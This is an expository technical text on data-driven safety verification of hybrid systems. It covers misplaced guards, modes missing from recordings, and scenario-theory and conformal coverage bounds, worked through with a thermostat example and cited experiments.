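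In a simulation, researchers generate the noise, so they know its bound. For a real machine, an engineer has to choose it. Suppose that in the scalar example the real a is 0.85 and the real noise reaches 0.1. The recorded steps are consistent with this, with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.05. If the engineer assumes a bound of 0.06, the formula gives [0.854, 0.926], which excludes the real a. The reachable set is also wrong because the calculation adds too little noise at every step. From state 1, the lowest next state it gives is 0.794, but the real system can reach 0.75. If states below 0.78 are unsafe, the engineer would have proved the system safe even though it can reach an unsafe state in one step.

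The data may not reveal that the assumed noise bound is too low. With a bound of 0.06, the exact consistent set is [0.89, 0.905], so some models still fit both steps. Once the assumed bound is below 0.05, no value of a fits, and a method that checks the constraints can report a contradiction. The plain formula never reports one, and with an assumed bound of 0.04 it returns [0.866, 0.914], a narrow interval that suggests precise knowledge of a. Lowering the noise bound always makes the result look better, so an engineer whose safety proof has just failed should be especially careful about revising the bound.

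For some kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, no finite bound is correct. A bound of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of Gaussian values, but a recording of 60 steps with five state variables contains 300 noise values. If they are independent, there is about a 56% chance that at least one exceeds the bound, and the theorem then no longer applies to the model set. A larger bound makes this less likely but widens the sets, since the width of ℳ in the plain formula is proportional to the bound. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bound with an error threshold calibrated on separate recordings, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a certain one.

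## Misplaced switching conditions and modes missing from the data

The reachable sets in the previous section are valid only if the engineer knows where the regions meet and assigns every reading to the right one. Engineers seldom know this for a learned automaton. Its guards may lie slightly off the true thresholds, and it may lack a mode that never occurred during data collection. A small disturbance term can account for an error in a flow, but not for a misplaced guard or a missing mode.

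### When a threshold is slightly off

As the first section showed, a tiny difference near a threshold can change the heater's next reading by about 2 degrees. A misplaced guard has the same effect. Suppose a learner puts the upper threshold at 21 degrees, but the real thermostat switches off at 21.05. If the reading is 21.02 with the heater on, the model predicts a next reading of 19.92, while the real one is 21.92. The error would still be 2 degrees if the real threshold were 21.03, so a better estimate of the threshold makes such errors less frequent but doesn't make them smaller.

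Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023) prove in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* that no learner can avoid this in general. They add up a learner's squared one-step prediction errors relative to a predictor that knows the system. Even with one state variable and two modes, an adversary who picks the states can force an expected total of at least T/2 over T steps. On the heater, if the data show only that the lower threshold is between 19.00 and 19.98, the adversary might pick 19.49. Whichever mode the learner predicts there, the other may be the true one. Observing the true mode narrows the interval, and the adversary then picks a temperature inside the narrower interval.

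Random noise defeats this adversary, which can no longer place the state exactly at the boundary. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees acts on the room before each reading, a reading has at most a 2% chance of falling into any given gap of 0.01 degrees. Under this kind of condition, the average error of Block and colleagues' learner shrinks towards zero. That is enough for good predictions on average, but a safety proof must also cover the remaining mistakes. At one reading a minute, 2% could still mean almost 30 wrong modes a day.

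If an engineer treats the misplaced threshold as an ordinary one-step error, the proof will fail even if the heater is safe. The disturbance bound would have to be at least 2 degrees, but the heater's safe range allows at most 1.1. Suppose instead that the model's disturbance is at most 0.2 degrees and the true thresholds are 19 − g and 21 + g, so the thermostat always switches a little late.

- If the heater is on after a reading, the room was below 21 + g. The next temperature is below 0.9(21 + g) + 3 + 0.2 = 22.1 + 0.9g.
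- If the heater is off after a reading, the room was above 19 − g. The next temperature is above 0.9(19 − g) + 1 − 0.2 = 17.9 − 0.9g.

The temperature therefore stays between 17.9 − 0.9g and 22.1 + 0.9g, which is within the safe range of 17 to 23 as long as g ≤ 1. Single runs jump by 2 degrees, but the interval containing all of them grows smoothly with g. For a disturbance bound d, the condition for staying in the safe range is 0.9g + d ≤ 1.1, so a larger guard error leaves less margin for disturbance.

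Ignoring the guard error can let an unsafe system pass verification. The heater log in the section on learning gave midpoint thresholds of 19.49 and 20.60 degrees. With a disturbance of 0.2, a model with these thresholds stays between 18.34 and 21.74 degrees. The model would satisfy a requirement that the room never fall below 18 degrees, but the real room, whose heater switches at 19 and 21, can fall to almost 17.9.

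### Continuous time, grazing runs and resets

The jump of 2 degrees comes partly from reading the temperature once a minute, since a heater that misses its threshold runs for another minute. If the thermostat instead reacts instantly and the room warms and cools at 1 degree a minute, a threshold that is 0.1 degrees too high delays the switch by 0.1 minutes. By then the real room is at 21.1 degrees and the model's is at 20.9, a deviation of 0.2 degrees. Halving the threshold error would halve the deviation.

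*Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard tool for this calculation. A saltation matrix is a linear map from a small deviation just before a switch to the deviation just after it. It accounts for the reset and for neighbouring runs switching at different times. With one variable and no reset, the matrix is a single number, the rate of change after the switch divided by the rate before it. For the room above, it is −1. Of two runs 0.1 degrees apart, the warmer one switches off sooner and ends up 0.1 degrees cooler than the other.

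The derivative of the reset alone can mispredict how a switch changes small errors in the state. In an example from Kong and colleagues, balls fall onto a slope and start to slide. The reset changes only their velocity, but because the balls land at different times, their positions go from being spread over a plane to lying on one line. The saltation matrix predicts this correctly. It gives a first-order estimate rather than a bound, so an engineer can use it to find the switches that amplify errors most but not to certify safety.

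The estimate fails when a run only grazes a guard, because it divides by the rate of approach, which falls to zero. Suppose the heater cannot warm the room above 21.05 degrees. In a model with its threshold at 21, the heater switches off and the room cools to 19. If the real threshold is 21.1, the heater never switches off and the room stays near 21.05. A guard error of 0.1 degrees again separates the runs by about 2 degrees, and this time a faster thermostat would not help.

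An error in a reset usually has a milder effect. If a learned ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce and the real one keeps 82%, the fifth bounce is about 28% higher than the model predicts. Using a range of bounce coefficients in the model covers this error. Resets cause more trouble when combined with a misplaced guard. If the real floor is 1 centimetre higher than the model's and the ball lands at 20 metres per second, the real ball bounces half a millisecond earlier. During that time the real ball moves up at about 16 metres per second while the model's moves down at 20. A bound on the velocity error at every instant must be at least 36 metres per second, though the positions differ by only a couple of centimetres.

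Engineers may not be able to tell from recordings which part of a model is wrong. Tang and Althoff made two models of a robot arm from the same data, one more precise for force and the other for position. The models place the start of contact 0.3 millimetres apart, which changes the predicted force by about 11 newtons at the contact stiffness that Tang and Althoff identified. The force model includes an error of ±72 newtons at the switch and ±89 newtons in the force reading, while the position model includes almost all of its force error in the reading. Engineers do not need to know the true source of the error if the uncertainty sets together are large enough.

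### Widening the guards

The direct remedy for a misplaced guard is to let the model switch anywhere in a band around the learned threshold. The modelled heater may switch off once the temperature reaches 21 − g and must do so by 21 + g. Inside the band, the verification tool follows both the on and off modes. A single proof then covers every thermostat whose thresholds stay within the bands, even if the thresholds drift from day to day.

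The width of the band can be estimated from recordings. In the heater log, the lower threshold must lie between 19.00 and 19.98 degrees and the upper one between 20.10 and 21.09. A model that allows any thresholds in these ranges, with a disturbance of 0.2, stays between 17.9 and 22.19 degrees. We can therefore still prove that the temperature stays between 17 and 23 degrees, but no longer the false claim that it never falls below 18. The remaining assumptions are that the log gives the right mode for each reading and that only temperature determines when the heater switches, and not, for example, the time of day.

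Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, widen a whole automaton at once by an operation they call δ-weakening. They write the flows, guards, resets, initial states and invariants as inequalities and relax each by δ. For a bouncing ball, the guard x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ, and the reset allows the speed after the bounce to differ from its nominal value by up to δ. They prove that the weakened automaton has every run of the original. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the same construction to check plans. Because the same δ applies to every condition, an engineer has to scale the variables so that it is sensible for both metres and metres per second.

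The tool dReach returns "safe" if the original automaton cannot reach an unsafe state within a limited time and number of switches, and "δ-unsafe" if the weakened one can. When both are true, it may return either. Suppose the temperature had to stay at or below 22.15 degrees. With exact thresholds it stays below 22.1, but with thresholds 0.1 off it can reach almost 22.19. A "safe" answer with δ = 0.1 would therefore be correct, but it would not rule out a violation by a thermostat that is 0.1 degrees off. To cover the guard error, the engineer has to weaken the automaton first and then verify the weakened version.

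Widening has drawbacks besides the lost margin. Wide guards slow the verification tool, as the spacecraft benchmark showed, and the widened model has runs that no real machine would produce. If a ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce and δ is 0.01, the ball in the widened model can leave the floor as fast as it arrived whenever it lands at 0.05 or slower. A proof that every bounce reduces the ball's speed then fails, although every real ball does slow down when it bounces.

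### A mode that no recording contains

Widening a guard does not help if the mode on the other side of it is missing from the model. How likely this is depends on how often the mode occurs. If a mode occurs in a share r of all runs, the probability that N independent runs all lack it is (1 − r)^N. For a mode that occurs in 1% of runs and 200 recordings, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Bringing it below 1% takes 459 recordings, or about 4,600 if the mode occurs in one run out of 1,000. With ten such modes, the probability of missing at least one can be up to ten times as high.

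The formula assumes independent runs. Two hundred heater logs from one mild autumn are not independent in whether they contain frost, and the true probability that they all miss a frozen window is close to 1. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, gives the general version, a product of factors 1 − r_i, where r_i is the probability that run i contains the event given that no earlier run did. This version is still exact, but an engineer can no longer calculate it from the overall frequency of the event.

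Suppose somebody opens a window in the heated room, which takes away 2 more degrees a minute. The flow with the heater off becomes 0.9x − 1. A room just above 19 degrees, where the heater stays off, falls to about 16.1 in one minute, which is unsafe.

If every recording comes from a room with the window shut, all the earlier results about the heater remain formally correct. The interval [17.9, 22.1] is still invariant for the two-mode model with disturbances of up to 0.2 degrees, the disturbance bound from the five-minute log still covers that log, and the set of models consistent with the data still contains the real flows for a closed window. But premise 2, that the model covers every behaviour of the real system, fails. Conformance, as Lützow and colleagues define it, requires the model to cover the system in every test case under which someone can operate it, and the recordings contain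 only some of these cases.

A large error inside a mode is harder to overlook. Suppose two flows both have slopes of at most 0.9 and differ by 2 degrees at some temperature. They then differ by more than 0.2 degrees at every temperature less than 1 degree away, so a test anywhere in that range would expose the error. Aguilar Martín proves a general version of this bound. The bound does not apply to a mode that begins with a jump, where a model can be exact on one side of a boundary and badly wrong on the other.

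### Accepted models that lacked a wall

Aguilar Martín measured the consequences in simulation. In each experiment, a program that simulates the system passes an acceptance test if it reproduces 40 random runs. A planner then tries many action sequences in the accepted program, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.

The simplest system is a cart on a track with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall. The tested model matches the system exactly except that it has no wall. Random runs hit the wall less often when it is further away. The table gives the planner's average return over 20 episodes. A cart that moved at random had a return of 0.53.

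| Position of the wall | Share of random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return with the true model | Return with the model that lacks the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | below 0.001% | 17.77 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

With the model that lacked the wall, the planner drove into the wall in every episode and stayed there, because each new plan again headed for the large reward. The results were similar for a pendulum with a hard stop and for a field with two round patches in which a moving object gets stuck. The measured acceptance rates also agreed with the formula. In one set of 300 acceptance tests with the wall at 8, the wrong model passed 66.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 66.2%.

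Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, and the share of runs that exposed the missing wall stayed the same, because the model is exact until the cart touches the wall. Testing the model on a separate acceptance sample helped, but only as much as adding the same number of runs to the first sample would. With 40 runs for building the model and 40 others for accepting it, the chance that both samples miss the wall is (1 − r)⁸⁰, where r is the chance that a single run touches it. At position 8, the chance that both samples miss the wall is 40%.

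In further experiments, language models (GPT-5.4 and a smaller version) wrote the simulation programs from the recorded runs and a description that left out the wall. With the wall at 8, all 20 independent samples without a collision led to an accepted program without a wall. When a sample contained collisions with the cart's wall or the pendulum's stop, the language models recovered the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Four of the six failed programs added a second stop that did not exist. Three of those four still passed a test on new runs, because no run reached the invented stop.

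For round patches and other two-dimensional regions, the language models recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts, often writing a straight boundary instead of a circle. The data were only part of the problem, since an ordinary least-squares fit of a circle found the patch in 12 of 20 samples. When the runs touched the patch from more directions, the fit succeeded in all 20 samples, but the language model still succeeded in none. When given the circle's centre, the language model worked out the radius exactly every time. A newer language model might well learn to fit a circle. But if a sample lacks the mode entirely, models with and without that mode give the same results for every recorded step, so no learning method can determine from the data which is right.

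These are small simulated systems without noise, and the damage depends on the planner. A different search method rarely simulated trajectories beyond the wall, and its losses were close to zero. This should give a designer little reassurance, because a planner that searches better is more likely to find the place where the model is wrong.

### Aiming the tests

The formula (1 − r)^N also shows that the risk falls as the event occurs in a larger share of runs. If an engineer can design tests in which it occurs in 20% of runs instead of 1%, 21 runs are about as likely to include it as 459 were before. For guards, this means starting runs close to a suspected threshold, as in the bisection experiment described earlier.

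Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, generated training data for a neural network by testing a simulated pair of remote-controlled trucks, one following the other. They first used an active learning algorithm to build a coarse finite automaton of the system from tests. It had six inputs, from hard braking to fast acceleration, and a few outputs, mainly ranges of the distance between the trucks, the shortest of which meant a crash. The automaton stays in a trap state after a crash, so the algorithm runs no tests on what happens next. The researchers then used the automaton to generate further tests that steered the trucks towards a crash, and trained the network on the detailed recordings. Its error in recognising crashes was a fifth of that of a network trained on random tests, and it reached a similar score with up to 1,000 times fewer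 training samples.

Tests can only create conditions that the tester controls. Here the tester controlled only the leading truck's acceleration, so no test could have produced a wet road. A targeted sample also doesn't show how often an event happens in normal use, and the coverage bounds in the next section require runs drawn from normal use.

Algorithms can also choose the inputs that should reveal the most about the model. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) tests this on a system with two resting states. Planning further ahead generally reduced the uncertainty more, though single runs varied. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) reports that, for linear systems, such inputs worked much better than random ones when the true system was one of four structured candidates, but the advantage was much smaller with 20 further candidates drawn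 at random around the true system. These algorithms only distinguish between the candidates they have, so they can't look for an open window unless it is one of them.

### Adding what the recordings lack

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording what happens. An engineer can obtain the missing flow by opening the window during a test. With the window open and the heater on, the flow is 0.9x + 1, so the room cools from 19 degrees to 18.1, 17.29 and 16.56 in successive steps. No choice of thresholds keeps the room safe if the window stays open, so the designer needs a stronger heater or a limit on how long the window may be open. The method relies on a complete list of faults and on staged faults resembling real ones.

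Engineers can sometimes use physical knowledge instead of a recording. If they know that no draught cools the room by more than 2 extra degrees a minute, they can include a disturbance that large in the model without recording the room with a window open. The check then fails immediately, because a room just above 19 degrees can fall to 15.9. The guarantee depends on the bound being right, and plausible background knowledge can be wrong. In Aguilar Martín's pendulum experiment, the language model Claude saw one stop and wrongly assumed there was a matching one on the other side. The resulting program still passed its acceptance test.

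A more cautious designer adds a catch-all mode in which anything may happen, and a transition to it for every event that the data do not contain. The learned cruise controller of Lin and colleagues needs a related completion step, which a later section describes. If the model could enter the catch-all mode at any time with no further conditions, every state would be reachable and no safety proof could succeed. A useful proof instead shows that the system is safe until an unseen event occurs, and that from every state in which such an event can occur, a backup action keeps the system safe.

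The second part is false for the heater read once a minute, because the room may already be at 16.1 degrees when a reading reveals the open window. With a reading every ten seconds, a room that starts at 19 would be at about 18.5 when the thermostat detects the unusual drop, leaving about half a minute for a backup heater to take effect. This approach assumes that the sensors reveal the event in time and that the backup works under conditions nobody has recorded.

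Development documents are another source of modes. Metzger, Schmitt and Schwenger (2022), in *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts*, build an automaton from test recordings and from the specification of a runtime monitor, a program that checks the machine's behaviour during operation. For an aircraft, such a specification has separate requirements for take-off, cruise and landing, so it already contains a rough list of phases and the conditions for moving between them. The construction has three steps:

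1. Extract the phases and their switching conditions from the specification.
2. Add a mode for every step of every recording, with the rate of change that the recording shows.
3. Merge modes in the same phase that share an incoming or outgoing action, and give the merged mode a range of rates that covers them all.

Merging lets the automaton allow behavior that is not in the recordings. In the aircraft example, the learned automaton matched the original except that it combined two landing modes that would look the same in any recording. Seven hand-picked recordings, or about 35 random ones, were enough to reconstruct an automaton with 14 modes, and reconstructing automata with more than 1,000 modes took seconds.

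Metzger and colleagues prove that the result covers the original system, restricted to the parts that the recordings visit, under three assumptions. The phases in the specification must be a coarser version of the real modes. The specification's switching conditions must be at least as permissive as the real guards. The recordings must pass through every mode often enough, which means more than six times for a mode with two incoming and two outgoing actions. Repeating one path that many times would not be enough in practice, because the proof needs passages that link all the mode's actions to each other.

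The last assumption is that every mode appears in the specification or the recordings. A mode that appears in neither, perhaps because the engineer doesn't know it exists, will be missing from the automaton too. The engineer can at least check the recordings against the phases in the specification. If the heater's specification has a phase for an open window and no recording enters it, the engineer can see the gap before anyone starts a proof.

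## What finite data can guarantee, and with what probability

Engineers cannot prove from recordings alone that a disturbance bound is large enough or that a list of modes is complete. But if the recorded runs are a random sample of the runs the machine will make in use, engineers can calculate the coverage, which is the probability that the model covers a new run. If a proof shows that the model never reaches an unsafe state, every covered run is safe, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most 1 minus the coverage.

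### Counting the fitted numbers

Scenario theory studies optimisation problems whose constraints come from random samples, and it bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint from a new sample. Suppose an engineer records 200 independent runs of the heater, finds the largest one-step prediction error in each, and sets the disturbance bound to the largest of these errors. The model fails to cover a new run only if that run's largest error exceeds all the others. Each of the 201 runs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the probability of failure is 1/201, and the expected coverage is about 99.5%.

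ConfID, which finds its disturbance sets with a linear program, fits d scaling factors instead of one. At most d of the recorded runs determine the solution, and removing any other run would leave it unchanged. A new run changes the solution only if it is one of these decisive runs, so for n recorded runs

expected coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1).

The program has auxiliary variables for every run, but Lützow and colleagues prove that, of its variables, only the scaling factors affect the coverage guarantee. With 200 runs, the guaranteed expected coverage is 96.5% for the KUKA models with 7 scaling factors and 93.5% for those with 13. With 24 factors, it would be 88.1%.

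The expected coverage is an average over all the data sets that the engineer might have recorded, and the actual data set may be an unlucky one. A second bound gives the confidence that the coverage is at least 1 − ε:

confidence ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The sum is the probability that fewer than d of n runs show an event that has probability ε in each run. For the heater, d = 1 and the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 200 runs and ε = 0.02, this is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the coverage is at least 98% with confidence 98.2%. The pendulum has five scaling factors, so d = 5. With 500 runs, its coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

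Lützow and colleagues checked the bounds on the simulated pendulum by repeating the identification 2,400 times with different data. Coverage fell below the level guaranteed at 99% confidence five times, when 24 would have been acceptable. The bounds were conservative because fewer than d = 5 runs determined the solution, with an average between 2.2 and 2.7 for reachset and trace conformance.

The theorem treats the nominal model as given. If an engineer also learns the flows and guards from the same 200 runs, they have fitted many more than d parameters, and the bound no longer applies. For the KUKA robot, the researchers fitted the friction terms on two trajectories and left those trajectories out of the identification.

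### What 98% coverage permits

Suppose somebody opens a window in one heater run out of a hundred, and the room becomes dangerously cold. By the formula for missing modes in the previous section, 200 recordings contain no such run with probability 13%. If they contain none, the engineer identifies a small disturbance bound, proves the model safe, and reports at least 98% coverage with 98.2% confidence. The report is correct, because the true coverage can be 99%. A thousand such heaters, each running once a day, would still produce about ten unsafe runs a day.

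If the recordings do include an open window, which is more likely, the proof fails and the engineer knows that there is a problem.

A run that the model doesn't cover can still be safe. The heater's proof tolerates errors of up to 1.1 degrees, so a run with an error of 0.3 would lie outside a model with a bound of 0.2 and still be harmless. But we can't tell from the data alone how much this extra margin raises the probability of a safe run. If the engineer had fixed the bound at 1.1 in advance and seen 200 runs within it, the formula would again give 98% coverage with 98.2% confidence. Any stronger claim needs an assumption about how rare large errors are.

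### Calibrating on separate runs

Conformal prediction also turns recorded errors into a coverage guarantee, but it divides the runs into two groups. The engineer fits a model to the first group and uses the second, the calibration set, to measure the model's error. Each calibration run gets a score, such as its largest prediction error, and one of the highest scores becomes the threshold. The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. With 100 calibration runs, a new run scores no higher than the fifth-largest calibration score with probability at least 95%.

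This probability is again an average over possible data sets. Huang and colleagues calculate that a single set of 100 runs has a 43.6% chance of giving coverage below 95%. Because an engineer normally calibrates only once, Huang and colleagues use the second-largest score instead, which reduces that chance to 3.7%.

The result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") statement. "Probably" refers to the confidence that the data set was not an unlucky one, and "approximately correct" refers to the coverage. Reaching 95% for both requires at least 59 runs, with the largest score as the threshold. Scenario theory's confidence bound is also a PAC statement, and the two calculations agree because using the r-th largest score as the threshold lowers the confidence exactly as much as fitting r scaling factors.

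Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two methods that split the data, the box method described earlier and a rescaling method. The rescaling method fits ConfID's scaling factors on some of the runs and then multiplies them all by one number calibrated on the rest. For reachset conformance on the quadrotor, which has 16 scaling factors, calibrating on 12 of the 200 runs is enough to match ConfID's expected coverage of 92%. But a threshold that depends on 12 runs varies a lot, so the guaranteed confidence that the coverage is at least 90% is 72% with splitting, compared with 86% with ConfID. Coverage fell below 90% in up to 16 of the 50 repetitions for the box method, up to 12 for the rescaling method, and none for ConfID.

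Splitting also works for a neural network with millions of parameters, because the calibration does not depend on how the engineer obtained the model.

### DryVR, an early approach

In 2017, probabilistic guarantees of this kind already supported a verification tool for hybrid systems, DryVR. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, assume that the engineer knows the switching logic, for example of an automatic emergency brake, but has only a simulator for the motion in each mode. DryVR learns how fast neighbouring runs in the same mode diverge. It looks for constants K and γ such that two runs that start a distance D apart are at most D·K·e^(γt) apart at time t. Taking logarithms gives

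ln(distance at time t / D) ≤ γt + ln K.

Every sampled pair of runs gives a point on a graph, and a linear program finds a low straight line above all the points. The tool then simulates a few runs and surrounds each with a band wide enough to contain its neighbours. While the heater is on, distances between runs shrink by 10% each minute, so K = 1 and γ = ln 0.9. One run from 20 degrees, with a band of 0.5 degrees that narrows at the same rate, contains every run that starts between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees for as long as the heater stays on.

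Fan and colleagues state that (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the line fails on less than a fraction ε of points. For ε = 1% and 99% confidence, this gives 461 samples. But their proof treats the line as fixed before sampling. Scenario theory, which accounts for the two numbers fitted to the samples, gives only 94.5% confidence with the same 461 samples. The samples must also be independent, and pairs of runs drawn from the same 20 simulations are not.

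In experiments, DryVR verified or refuted each driving scenario within four minutes. The line it learned was correct for 96% of test points after more than 10 simulations per mode, and for over 99.9% after more than 20. But a simulation has between 100 and 10,000 time points, so even one wrong point in a thousand could affect a large share of the runs. DryVR's "safe" verdict is sound only if the learned constants are right for every run.

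### Calibrated reachable sets

Huang and colleagues use calibration to replace the known noise bound that data-driven reachability needs. Their method, conformalized data-driven reachability, has five steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the training runs by least squares.
2. For each calibration run, predict the whole run from its starting state and its actual inputs.
3. Divide the prediction errors by their typical size at each time step, and take the largest result as the run's score.
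4. Choose the threshold from the scores.
5. Propagate the set of starts and inputs through the model, and add a box at each step whose size is the threshold times the typical error.

One score summarises each whole run, so the number of calibration runs needed does not grow with the length of the prediction, and the 59 runs are enough for either 5 steps or 50 steps.

A test on a simulated system with five variables used 100 training runs and 100 calibration runs of five steps. For one kind of noise, matrix zonotopes computed with the true noise bound gave final sets with 2.6 times the volume of the calibrated sets. When the noise in each variable was independent, the ratio was 47 million, or about 34 times the width in each direction. The comparison slightly favours the calibrated sets, because they have to cover only 95% of runs, while matrix zonotopes cover all noise within the bound.

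Huang and colleagues then changed the starting states and the controller after calibration. They compared their method with two that calibrate the states directly, one using the fitted model and one using only the average recorded run. The table shows the share of test runs that stayed inside the computed sets, where the target was 95%.

| Change after calibration | Calibrated prediction error | Calibrated states, with model | Calibrated states, no model |
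|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| runs start at the corners of the starting set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| a feedback controller chooses the inputs | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| corner starts and a constant extreme input | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

Prediction error consists of noise and model error, and the noise does not depend on a run's starting state or controller. The other two methods learn the region the recorded states occupied, and a new controller can take the system outside it. The more robust sets have about six times the volume.

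These tests used systems without modes. For nonlinear systems, the method fits a separate linear-plus-constant model for each time step. In heater data, some rooms may be warming while others are cooling at the same minute, and a single model for that minute would fit neither group well.

### The limits of sampling without a model

Other methods run the system from random starting states and estimate the reachable set from the end states alone. Such an estimate can have high coverage and still miss states far outside it. Suppose the heater is on and the room's starting temperature is uniformly distributed between 19.5 and 20.01 degrees. After one minute, the room has reached 21 degrees in about 2% of runs, and the heater switches off. At minute 2, the room is at about 19.9 degrees in those runs and between 21.495 and 21.9 degrees in all the others. An estimate that contains only the upper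 interval has about 98% coverage, but it misses states about 1.6 degrees below it.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples it takes to find the whole set to within a distance r. They assume that the starting set has no thin spikes, that the sampling neglects no part of it, and that neighbouring runs separate at a bounded rate L. Let n be the number of variables, T the time horizon and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. If the number of samples is below

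(e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

every estimation method fails with probability above δ on at least one system that meets the assumptions. Take R = 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 5%, and let distances at most double over the horizon. The formula then gives about 115 samples for two variables, 115,000 for five and 11.5 billion for ten. Their upper bound, a number that is always enough to leave no part of the set further than r from a sample, is about 84,000 for two variables.

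This doesn't contradict the 59 runs that give 95% coverage in any dimension, since the missing 5% may lie anywhere.

The theorem describes the worst case, but simulated robot arms behaved similarly. The rates that Liu and colleagues measured imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. An algorithm that searches for extreme end states reduced these factors to about 7 and 23. The theorem also excludes systems like the heater, in which nearby runs can diverge abruptly at a threshold.

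If the model contains the guard, the reachability tool follows both branches even when no sample took the rarer one, and the data are needed only to measure the model's prediction error.

### Runs that are not independent

The sample size in the formulas is the number of independent runs, which is often smaller than the total number of runs in a data set. If an engineer records 20 runs in each of ten houses, the sample size for a property of the house, such as draughtiness, is ten. If one in ten of all houses is draughty, the probability that the data include no draughty house is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the 200 runs came from 200 different houses, this probability would be below one in a billion.

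In the KUKA data, each test case is a half-second window drawn at random from recordings of 34 trajectories. The draws are independent, so the guarantee holds for further windows from those 34 trajectories. Whether it also holds for a new movement depends on how well the 34 represent the robot's work.

### A different use, or a different controller

Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the conditions under which the engineer collected the data. If the engineer designs the test runs to excite the system strongly, the bound holds for runs like these but not for normal use.

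A new controller changes the conditions even if the machine stays the same, because it drives the machine into different states. For example, the misplaced heater threshold in the previous section causes large errors only at readings between 21 and 21.05 degrees. These readings are rare in the recorded runs, but a new heating schedule that holds the room near 21 degrees would make them common.

Calibration can itself change which states a system visits. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, study a learned safety filter, which replaces an ordinary controller with a backup controller whenever the next state looks dangerous. They first measure how much the filter overestimates safety and correct it by a calibrated amount. The corrected filter switches at different moments, so the system no longer visits the states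 that the calibration data came from. They therefore keep the corrected filter unchanged, run it from new starting states drawn as in deployment, and calibrate again on the smallest safety margin in each complete run. They would have to repeat this second calibration after any later change to the filter. The filter has no guarantee until this calibration is complete, so the first runs belong in a simulator or under supervision.

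Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn a neural model of the system and its controller together. After training, they calibrate the model's errors on 1,000 runs. They then use reachability analysis from 2,000 other starting states to check whether the predicted states, widened by the calibrated errors, avoid the unsafe region. On a cart that balances a pole, their controller had useful safety guarantees for at least 50 steps, while controllers from other training methods had none beyond 20 steps.

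The lower bound on the probability of a safe run is the share of sampled starting states that pass the check, reduced by a sampling margin and then multiplied by 0.9 for the calibration coverage and 0.95 for the confidence. With 2,000 starting states the margin is 0.03, so the bound cannot exceed 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, even if every state passes. Calibrating for 99% coverage instead of 90% would raise this ceiling to 91%. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average, so the uncovered runs could all begin in the same small region.

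### Per run or per hour

The number of misses a coverage figure allows in a given time depends on the length of each run. The KUKA models cover about 98% of half-second windows. If the robot's work resembles the recordings, the model misses about 144 of the 7,200 windows in each hour. For a heater whose runs last a day, 98% coverage allows about seven uncovered days a year.

The method of Huang and colleagues covers a complete run with one score, but each calibration run must then be as long as the period guaranteed. For example, guaranteeing an hour of operation requires hour-long calibration runs.

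### One failure in a million

Suppose the engineer wants to show that fewer than one run in a million is unsafe. If n independent runs contain no failure, the claim holds with 95% confidence once (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 million runs.

Reaching 99% confidence takes 4.6 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the engineer needs 4.7 million runs in total for 95% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to coverage. A model with one scaling factor needs 3.0 million runs to reach 99.9999% coverage, and a model with five needs about 9.2 million.

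A target of one failure in a million hours requires 3.0 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years. Cutting the recordings into shorter windows does not help, because the permitted failure rate per window falls by the same factor. A fleet of 1,000 machines could collect the hours in about four months if the software stays the same and the machines' conditions are independent. Simulated runs are much cheaper, but their guarantee applies only to the simulator.

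Data alone can support claims about failure rates of one in a hundred or a thousand runs, but claims about one in a million usually also depend on physical knowledge.

### Correcting for a change in conditions

Weighted calibration is one way to handle a change in conditions. It weights each calibration run by how common its conditions are in use relative to the data. Suppose cold mornings make up 10% of the recorded heater runs but 40% of winter use. Each cold run has weight 4 and every other run has weight 2/3. If ten of 200 scores exceed the threshold, all from cold mornings, the threshold misses 5% of the recorded runs but about 20% of winter runs. To bring the winter share down to 5%, the engineer has to raise the threshold until at most two cold runs exceed it.

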